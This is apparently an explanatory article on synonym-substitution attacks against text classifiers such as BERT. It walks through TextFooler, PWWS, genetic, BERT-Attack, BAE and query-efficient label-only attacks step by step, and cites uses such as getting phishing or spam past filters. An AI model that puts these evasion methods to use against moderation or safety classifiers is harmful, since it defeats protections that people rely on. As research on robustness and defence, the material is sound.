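# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers to synonym substitution

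## Text classifiers and what counts as fooling them

A text classifier is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns it one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into "spam" and "not spam". Other classifiers flag patients' posts that describe an adverse drug reaction, or mark a news item as good or bad for a company's earnings. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. On some standard tests, the better ones pick the right label more than nine times in ten. But swapping a few words for near-synonyms can change the label, even though a human reader would judge the altered text the same way as before. A synonym substitution attack searches for such swaps, and the classifier under attack is called the target model. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's ability to keep giving the correct label despite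 the swaps.

### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first looks up a list of numbers for each word, called the word's embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways. Each embedding works like the coordinates of a point, so one can compute the distance between any two words. Later layers combine the embeddings into one list that represents the whole text, and the last layer turns that list into a score for each label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

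The usual target model in this research is BERT, a network from Google. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018), the network first cuts a text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, and puts a special marker in front. Each piece starts out as the sum of three embeddings: one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one that tells apart the two halves of a paired input, which tasks such as comparing two sentences need. Twelve layers follow in the smaller version of BERT. In each layer the numbers for every piece take in information from all the other pieces, to the left and to the right, so that "film" ends up with different numbers in different sentences. Classification uses only the final list at the marker, which is 768 numbers long. Call it C. Each label k has its own list of 768 weights, Wₖ, and the network gives label k the probability

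pₖ = exp(C · Wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(C · Wⱼ)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over all the labels. The division makes the probabilities add up to one. A swapped word changes one embedding at the bottom, and through the twelve layers that change reaches C.

BERT learns in two stages. In pre-training, it processes 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, and learns mainly by predicting a random 15% of the word pieces, most of them hidden, from the words on both sides. Attackers later used this ability to fill gaps to generate replacement words. In fine-tuning, an engineer adds weights for the labels, which are the only new part, and then adjusts all of the network's parameters on labelled examples of the task. The smaller version has 110 million parameters and the larger has 340 million. Fine-tuning is fast enough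 that anyone with the pre-trained network can replicate all of the results in *BERT* in at most an hour on a single Google TPU, which probably helped make the model the standard object of study. On SST-2, a test of whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, the two versions scored 93.5% and 94.9%.

### One changed word, and a definition

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a one-word change that fools a classifier. A BERT model fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films". The changed sentence is still negative, since it still advises readers to skip the films and buy something else.

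To state the failure exactly, write a text x as its words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives it, and let y be the correct label. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, attach to each position i a candidate set S(x, i), which holds the words that may stand there and always includes the original. The allowed texts, B(x), are all those that one can build by taking one word from each candidate set. An adversarial example is then a text x′ for which

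f(x) = y, x′ ∈ B(x), and f(x′) ≠ y.

The condition f(x) = y excludes texts that the classifier already gets wrong. A classifier is robust at x if B(x) contains no adversarial example. This is a demanding requirement because the number of allowed texts is the product of the sizes of the candidate sets. If 33 words in a review have eight alternatives each, the review has 9³³ versions, or about 3 × 10³¹. Jia and colleagues put the median number of versions at 10³¹ and the maximum at 10²⁷¹ for reviews from IMDB, a common test collection.

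The definition assumes that y is still the correct label for every text in B(x), and only the candidate sets ensure that the meaning is preserved. Morris and colleagues instead state the requirements explicitly as constraints, which are tests that an altered text must pass. There are four kinds, requiring the text to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share enough characters with the original, and not look tampered with to a reader. Which constraints apply depends on the use. Even a perfect synonym can be unacceptable. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In practice, a valid adversarial example is one that fools the target model while keeping the meaning, the grammar and the correct label. Researchers disagree about how often real attacks produce valid examples.

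Some attacks replace one word at a time and recompute which words fit after each swap. Jia and colleagues point out that this makes the set of reachable texts hard to define, since one swap can allow or rule out others. Their own candidate sets depend only on the original text, so it is clear which texts a guarantee about "all allowed texts" covers.

### Why a text is not like a picture

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the standard case, in which the original picture x and the altered picture x′ can look identical to the eye and the distance ‖x − x′‖ between them is very small. The method suits pictures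 because pixels are numbers. An attacker with access to the network can use calculus to find whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, then change them all by an amount too small to see.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. The embedding space is continuous, but nearly all of its points correspond to no word, so an attacker who computes the ideal direction must still choose an existing word. Any change is also visible. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, considered moving every word to a near neighbour, but rejected the idea because the resulting sentences would look odd to a reader. Researchers can test whether a change to a picture is invisible by showing people the two versions side by side. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that this test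 makes no sense for text, where the difference is plain to see.

Researchers have therefore had to choose a replacement for invisibility. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that try to keep the text looking almost the same, for instance by using small misspellings, from attacks that try to preserve its meaning. Synonym substitution is of the second kind. The drawback is that people must ultimately judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, while a computer can measure exactly how much a picture has changed.

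Because text is discrete, a defender can count the possible alterations. If an opponent may replace at most r words of an n-word text, and each position has at most v candidates, there are on the order of (nv)ʳ altered texts, and for small r a computer can try them all. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* for a sample of 200 test texts from each of their datasets. On IMDB reviews, 87.3% of the texts kept their correct BERT label under every possible one-word swap, 74.1% under every combination of two and 61.5% under every combination of three. Checking three swaps took an average of an hour and three quarters for each text that passed, and the paper reports no figures for four.

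### How much the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the target model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and "black-box" for one who can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Intermediate cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, are called "gray-box". Black-box attacks are score-based if the model returns its confidence in its labels, and label-only if it returns just the label. NIST calls label-only attacks "decision-based", and other authors call them "hard-label".

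Research on adversarial attacks has moved roughly from attacks that need more access to the classifier to attacks that need less. The first instances that NIST lists date from 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that adversarial examples exist for simple linear spam filters, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues' work on images. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) extended the attacks to neural networks for text, using white-box access to a film-review classifier. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. The researchers computed how its output would respond to a small change in each coordinate of a word's embedding, then picked the dictionary word whose difference from the original was closest to the direction that would push the classifier towards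 an error. Changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 was enough to make the classifier wrong on all 2,000 reviews in its training set. But the substitutions did not have to make sense. One changed "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is ungrammatical and so not a fair test of a classifier. The paper left grammar and meaning to future work.

Alzantot and colleagues designed an attack that aimed to preserve meaning and needed only the model's confidence scores. It replaced words with near-synonyms that a language model judged to fit the context. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier, another LSTM, was 78% confident that it was negative. After the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying" and made two milder changes, the classifier called the review positive with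 59.8% confidence. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It also succeeded on 70% of 500 items in textual entailment, where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another. The attacked sentences in that task average nine words, leaving far fewer words to change, but in one case replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the model's answer from "follows from" to "contradicts".

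The search is harder when the attacker sees only labels, because the attacker can't see whether a swap has brought the text closer to flipping. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore starts by putting random synonyms into as many as 30% of the positions until the label flips. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target. NIST reports that researchers used such a shadow model to get past the email protection system of the security company ProofPoint.

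A white-box result shows what an attacker with full knowledge of the model could do, so defenders use it for stress tests. It can overestimate the risk from someone who can only post a comment and see whether it stays up.

### Opponents and ordinary writers

Robustness to synonym substitution matters for two reasons. An opponent may edit a text to gain something, such as getting a phishing email past a filter or a fake review past a moderator. People also word things differently without trying to fool the classifier. If a patient writes "woozy" where another would write "dizzy," the report can be misclassified.

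In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complain that most work mixes security with evaluation, explanation and the production of extra training data. They ask that research on security use security tasks and the goals of real attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. Film reviews, the most popular test bed, are a weak candidate. Real attackers also may not bother with optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing web page detector in which the 100 adversarial examples the researchers identified relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. Those examples were images, so they are only suggestive for text.

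If there is an opponent, it also matters who finally reads the text. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to get an offensive message past a filter does not need to hide the edits, as long as the message still offends. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, argue that text people will read has to seem natural, since a phishing email in strange English puts its target on guard. Both are right about their own cases. An attacker has to deceive a victim but not an accomplice, so security researchers should specify which kind of reader they assume.

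Against an opponent who can try thousands of variants, the worst case matters, because the opponent needs only one that works. The relevant evidence is how often strong attacks succeed and, on the defender's side, proofs that no allowed variant works. For ordinary writers, the relevant figure is an average, the share of possible wordings of a text that get the wrong label.

Yang and colleagues measured both on the same BERT model. Their attack changed the model's label on 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews by replacing about 4.5 words per review, in reviews that average 215 words. They also generated 5,000 random variants of each of 1,000 test reviews, replacing up to a quarter of the words. For 90.7% of these reviews, the model classified more than 90% of the variants correctly. Most reviews therefore have adversarial examples close to them, but these are rare among the possible variants, so finding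 one usually takes a search rather than random substitution.

The random variants were probably a harsher test than they sound. There are far more ways to change fifty words than five, so a uniform random draw consists almost entirely of heavily altered texts, and BERT still classified most of them correctly. Some of the remaining 9.3% may not be failures of robustness, since BERT mislabels 7.7% of the IMDB test set without any alteration. But a review passes this test even if BERT mislabels nearly one in ten of its variants, which would be a poor record for a system that screens reports of drug reactions. Unlike the random method, people also favour common synonyms and ones that suit the sentence, and random draws cannot show whether that makes errors rarer or more frequent.

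A proof that no allowed variant changes the label covers ordinary writers as well as opponents, provided that the writers' words are in the candidate sets. A successful attack shows only that at least one variant changes the label. A good average result does not rule out such a variant, so it gives little assurance against an opponent who is searching for one.

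## How an attack picks and replaces words

An attack that searches for one of these rare variants must determine which words to replace, what to replace them with and when to stop. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents software that rebuilds 16 published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable parts. A goal function measures how close a text has come to fooling the target model. Most attacks on classifiers accept any wrong label, so their goal is to lower the correct label's score. A transformation generates the candidate set for a word. Constraints remove substitutions that seem to break the grammar or change the meaning. A search method determines which substitutions to try and which to keep.

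Most new attacks reuse parts of older ones and change one or two, which makes their published success rates hard to compare. A new attack may have a higher success rate than an earlier one because it searches better, or because it considers more candidate words or has a looser constraint.

### Where the candidates come from

The oldest source of replacement words is a thesaurus. WordNet, a hand-made database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) use WordNet in their attack, PWWS, which pools the synonyms from all of a word's senses. This can change the meaning of a sentence, as Chiang and Lee (2022) show in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* In the review "I highly recommend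 it", PWWS may replace "recommend" with "commend", which matches the sense the reviewer meant, or with "urge", which belongs to another sense.

PWWS also replaces names, but not with synonyms. It swaps a place for another place, or a person for another person, and chooses the most frequent name that never occurs in texts with the correct label. In news classification, the new name suggests the wrong topic and changes what the article reports.

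Word embeddings are the second source: an attack can take the words closest to the original. Ordinary embeddings are poor at this because opposites, which occur in much the same contexts, get similar embeddings. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this by moving the embeddings after training. They measure the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and minimise the sum of three costs:

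- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which is positive until the two are at right angles
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself
- for each pair of words that were close together at the start, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance.

The last term in the objective keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On a standard test, the correlation between the distances and people's ratings of similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for the stronger Paragram embeddings.

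The example of "afford" shows why attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings depend heavily on the later checks. A request for the 50 nearest words always returns 50 words, but few English words have anything like 50 synonyms.

Neither source depends on the rest of the sentence, so a list of words similar to "poor" may offer "broke" for "The restaurant service was poor". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead hides the word and uses BERT to predict what belongs there. The predictions fit the context and the grammar, but they aren't based on the original word, so BERT may well propose "bad" when "good" is hidden in "the food was good".

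Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the word visible and take BERT's most probable outputs at that position. Their example is "I like the cat", where "dog" would be just as good a guess if "cat" were hidden. Leaving the word in place pulls the predictions towards its meaning, and a single pass through BERT yields candidates for every position at once. BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary. Rare words need extra work because BERT splits them into pieces. With 48 proposals for each piece, a word in three pieces has 110,592 possible replacements, which the attack ranks by how probable BERT finds them. (Chiang and Lee attribute the two methods the other way round, but the original papers are clear about which is which.)

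The table sets out how five well-known attacks combine their parts. All of them also refuse to replace function words such as "the".

| Attack | Candidates | Main checks | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Rank words by deletion, then replace in that order |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | None | Rank words by saliency and best available swap |
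| Genetic attack | 8 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word distance, fit according to a language model, limit on words changed | Evolve a population of altered texts |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions with the word visible | Sentence similarity, limit on words changed | Rank words by masking, then replace in that order |
| BAE | BERT's predictions with the word hidden | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Rank words by deletion, then replace in that order |

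### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler became the standard attack for comparison. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who sees the target model's confidence scores and nothing else. It starts by finding out which words matter. For each word wᵢ of a text x with correct label y, it deletes the word, queries the model again, and computes the importance score

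I(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without wᵢ).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's importance score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler then sorts the words by importance and drops function words from the list.

Starting from the top of the list, TextFooler collects the 50 words closest to each word wᵢ in the counter-fitted embeddings, excluding any below a minimum similarity. It keeps those with the same part of speech as wᵢ. It then substitutes each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It discards candidates that make the sentence too different and queries the target model with the rest.

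If any candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers P(y | x) the most and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy, so it never goes back to undo a replacement. If TextFooler runs out of words before the label changes, the attack fails.

Jin and colleagues state a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, but the value that applies in practice is 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's source code, analysis of their released program and some test results pointed to 0.5, and TextAttack's version uses that value. The published results probably rest on 0.5 too, which allows noticeably looser synonyms than the paper suggests.

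The same source file corrects an error in the sentence check. Similarity should be 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the two sentences' lists of numbers. The released program left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5, which is equivalent to a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84, on the correct scale. The error made the check stricter, since a threshold of 0.5 on the correct scale would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees.

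The check still has gaps. TextAttack's version uses a 15-word window and skips shorter texts. It also compares each new text with the previous one, so small changes can add up to a large one. The part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which is consistent with an error Jin and colleagues report from their own output, where "is biking" became "is motorcycle".

### A worked example

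Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The staff were friendly and the room was spotless" a 0.96 probability of being positive. The scores in this example are invented.

Deleting "spotless" lowers the probability to 0.70, so its importance is 0.26. Deleting "friendly" lowers it to 0.81, an importance of 0.15. "Staff" scores 0.02 and "room" 0.01, and the other words are function words. TextFooler therefore begins with "spotless". The part-of-speech filter removes one of the neighbours it finds, "cleanliness", because it is a noun. The table shows a few of the remaining candidates, with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.84.

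| Word | Candidate | Sentence similarity (invented) | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotless | immaculate | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| spotless | unblemished | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| spotless | stainless | 0.78 | no query |
| friendly | cordial | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| friendly | amicable | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| friendly | genial | 0.91 | 0.38 |

"Stainless" fails the sentence check. Neither of the other two candidates brings the probability below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "unblemished", which lowers the probability more, and moves on to "friendly". All three candidates for "friendly" change the label. "Genial" lowers the probability the most, but TextFooler chooses "cordial" because it leaves the sentence most similar to the original. The result is "The staff were cordial and the room was unblemished", which the classifier labels negative.

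The attack took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the candidates. With full candidate lists, it could have needed up to 50 queries for each of the two words.

But the sentence has only nine words, so TextAttack's version would have skipped the sentence check. If "stainless" brought the probability down to 0.41, the attack would have stopped after one swap and reported success with "the room was stainless".

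### The 2019 results

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five collections. After-attack accuracy is the share of texts that the model still labels correctly once the attack has finished.

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
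| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (four topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

When these numbers were measured, BERT was the strongest model available for the tests, and it held up better than older networks such as an LSTM, whose accuracy fell to 0.3% on IMDB. The fake-news classifier kept the highest accuracy under attack because the attack could easily make a real article look fake but could rarely make a fake one look real. The figures include every substitution that passed TextFooler's own checks, but human raters in later studies rejected many of those.

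Much of the attack's success depends on how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on the film-review sentences and 80.8% on AG's News. Removing the sentence check had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2% on the film-review sentences and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. The check was therefore blocking some successful attacks, but not many.

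Morris and colleagues reran the attack on their own BERT models. It succeeded on 88.7% of the film-review sentences, compared with 86.7% in the original paper, and on 79.5% of AG's News texts, compared with 86.7%. On IMDB, it succeeded on all 100 reviews they tried, compared with 85.0% in the original paper. Since success rates can differ this much between two fine-tuned copies of the same network, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

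### Other ways to search

TextFooler sets the order in which it will replace words before checking whether they have useful synonyms. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues that instead tries every synonym of every word, makes the best swap, and starts again. This takes many queries, such as 1,000 per swap for a text with 100 replaceable words and ten synonyms for each.

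PWWS goes through all the synonyms only once. For each word it finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, and records that drop as ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency, which is the drop when an "unknown word" marker takes its place:

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown).

It then replaces words in descending order of

Hᵢ = [exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] · ΔPᵢ

until the label changes. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.30 but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.05, while another has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym worth 0.20. TextFooler would start with the first word. PWWS starts with the second, whose score is about three times as high. The exponential gives saliency only a mild influence, since a word with saliency 0.30 gets just 1.35 times the weight of a word with none.

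Ren and colleagues compared this ordering with ordering by saliency alone, using the same WordNet synonyms. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed 3.8% of the words. Ordering by saliency alone reduced accuracy to 9.6% and changed 14.4% of the words. The main advantage of PWWS was therefore that it needed fewer swaps. PWWS was far less effective on AG's News, where the same type of network kept an accuracy of 56.7%.

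A greedy attack can also get stuck because it may miss two swaps that work well together but look unpromising alone. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues instead works on 60 copies of the text at once, making one substitution in each. It picks the word to replace at random, favouring words with more near neighbours. For that word, it takes the eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, keeps the four that fit best according to a language model, and uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

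If no copy has fooled the model, the attack breeds a new generation. The best copy survives unchanged. Each of the others comes from two parents, drawn at random with a preference for those closest to fooling the model. The child takes each word from one parent or the other and then receives one more substitution. The attack runs for at most 20 generations and may change at most 20% of a review.

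The population makes the attack more successful. The full attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews, while applying the same substitution step greedily to a single copy succeeded on 52%. But 60 copies with four candidates each require roughly 300 queries per generation. Li and colleagues tested the genetic attack against BERT on only 50 IMDB reviews. It used 6,493 queries per review and reduced accuracy to 45.7%, while TextFooler used 1,134 and reduced it to 13.6%. The genetic attack also works with fewer candidates and stricter limits than TextFooler, so finding out which search is better would require testing both under the same constraints.

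Like TextFooler, BERT-Attack ranks the words and then replaces them in order, but it measures each word's importance by masking it instead of deleting it. On IMDB it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% after changing 4.4% of the words, and used 454 queries. It uses fewer queries than TextFooler partly because it stops at the first candidate that changes the label, while TextFooler tests the whole list to choose the most faithful one. BERT-Attack's sentence check is also loose. TextAttack's version requires a cosine similarity of 0.2 over the whole text, which a long review with a few altered words would almost always pass, while TextFooler's threshold corresponds to about 0.88 over 15 words.

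BAE chooses words by their deletion scores, considers 50 predictions for each gap, and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. When it only replaced words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 46% under BAE and 32% under TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the attacking and attacked BERT models started from the same parameters, so the words that one proposes may affect the other's predictions less. BAE did better against older networks on several datasets. It can also insert words beside the existing ones, and when it both replaced and inserted words, BERT's accuracy fell to 16%. Results for this combined attack do not measure robustness to synonyms, because inserting words goes beyond synonym substitution.

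### Attacks with more access, and with less

With access to the network's internals, an attacker can do without most of the trial and error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, compute how the training loss J, which measures how wrong the model is, responds to small movements of each word's embedding. They then estimate the effect of replacing w with a candidate ŵ as

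(ŵ − w) · ∇J,

where ŵ and w stand for the two embeddings and ∇J is the gradient of the loss at w. A large positive value means that the swap moves the embedding in a direction that makes the model more wrong. One gradient computation covers all the candidates for all the words. The estimate is reliable only for small movements, and a swap is a jump from one word to another, so the attack recomputes the gradient after each substitution. In tests on convolutional networks and LSTMs, it was about 20 times faster than existing attacks and either matched or came close to the best of them. Speed was the purpose, since the researchers wanted to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

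The label-only attack in the previous section starts from a heavily altered text with the wrong label and works back towards the original. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes two later methods designed to choose a better route. LeapAttack uses random sampling to estimate the boundary between the labels and moves the text closer to it in steps. HQA-Attack estimates directions in the embedding space that lead to better replacements. More recent label-only attacks include *OASIS* (2026) and *PivotAttack* (2026). PivotAttack works under a limited query budget and was tested on the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 as well as BERT.

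### Fewer queries

A researcher with a copy of the model can easily run a thousand queries per text. Someone attacking an online service may have to pay for those queries and risks being noticed, since providers can watch for accounts that send long runs of similar texts. Large models also take longer to answer each query, so even researchers who only want to test a classifier have a reason to use fewer queries.

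An attack can save queries in the ranking step, which uses one for every word. An earlier method, BinarySelect, removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the model's confidence more, and repeats until one word is left. It can miss an important word in the less important half. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) first split the text into sentences, find the most influential one, and test individual words only once the remaining segment is short.

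On IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the sentence-based method took 362 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for testing every word and 484 for BinarySelect. The success rate was 98% or 99% in each case. The fall from 484 to 362 illustrates the paper's headline saving of up to 25.82%, but the saving over testing every word is 15%. With Llama 3 as the target, the sentence-based versions saved nothing, since they needed between 436 and 459 queries and testing every word needed 430. Improving the ranking step can save only a limited number of queries. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so about half of the 425 queries in the DistilBERT test went on the first ranking and the rest on trying out replacements.

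Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, shorten both steps by doing the work in advance. They took the 200 most frequent content words in IMDB reviews and ran a modified TextFooler on 100 reviews containing each word, recording which substitutions changed the label. They scored each substitution by how much it lowered the model's confidence, how often it worked, how influential the word was in a simple approximation of the model, and how little it altered the meaning. They kept separate lists for positive and negative reviews because a swap that works in one direction rarely works in reverse. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can change a review's label from positive to negative, but the reverse swap need not change a negative label to positive.

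For each new review, the attack applies the highest-scoring substitutions from the list until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. Against BERT on IMDB, it succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries. The closest competitor, E2A, needed an average of 39.26. E2A also learns from other texts which words to replace, but it does not rank the replacements.

The average leaves out the queries used to build the lists. It also comes from a version that had already been trained on 2,000 reviews from the test set; without that training, the attack needed 29.11 queries and succeeded 98.51% of the time. The comparison with older attacks is less certain. Enhos and colleagues report 107 queries for TextFooler, about a tenth of the 2019 figure and fewer than the 215 it would need just to rank the words of an average review. They may have shortened the reviews or counted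 queries differently. They also fine-tuned their target model on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool.

In the test more relevant to real attacks, Enhos and colleagues built the lists on a similar model and then attacked the target. Without any practice on test reviews, they succeeded 97.73% of the time, using 31.22 queries per review. An attacker with a comparable model could therefore do the demanding work of building the lists in private, and the target's owner would see only about 31 queries per text.

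## Whether the replacement words keep the meaning

The success rates reported so far include any text that changes the label and passes the attack's own checks. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. Many readers would also judge the altered review to be negative. Critics of this research argue that such cases are common because many of the "synonyms" are not synonyms, and that a classifier that reacts to them may be working correctly.

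### What readers make of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues illustrate their four constraints with altered versions of the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", each of which violates one constraint. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling other words leaves too few of the original characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows the period would suspect tampering.

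Morris and colleagues then checked how well two attacks met these constraints: TextFooler against BERT, and the genetic attack against an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers compare each one with its original. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They had set the pass mark at 4 (agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

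The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Earlier studies reported better ratings, probably because they asked how "similar" the two texts were. Two long passages that differ in three words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. Even with the clearer question, only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer on average.

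### The same attack with stricter checks

Morris and colleagues next built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints. To set a threshold for single words, they showed raters pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated examples at several levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They measured sentence similarity with a BERT-based encoder, so this figure is not on the same scale as TextFooler's sentence threshold. TFAdjusted also rejects any swap that makes LanguageTool report a new error.

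| Texts | Success against BERT, TextFooler | Success against BERT, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall in success. Dropping only that threshold raised success on IMDB back to 87.1%. Dropping only the sentence check raised it to 45.0%, and dropping only the grammar check to 15.0%.

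The same software let them compare TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic search under equal constraints, which the original papers had not done. On film-review sentences, the greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0% with TextFooler's loose constraints. With the strict constraints, the rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%. TextFooler's search was slightly less successful, so its higher published success rate came from its looser constraints. Under those constraints, however, the greedy search needed only 77 queries per text, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with a few points for changing the search. Even with its extra effort, the genetic search found few additional examples under the strict constraints, which suggests that there weren't many left to find.

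### From single swaps to whole texts

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, and took 100 word swaps from each attack. They showed crowd workers one swap at a time, with the changed word in an 11-word stretch of its text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. A swap counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". TextFooler had the highest share of acceptable swaps, at only 24%.

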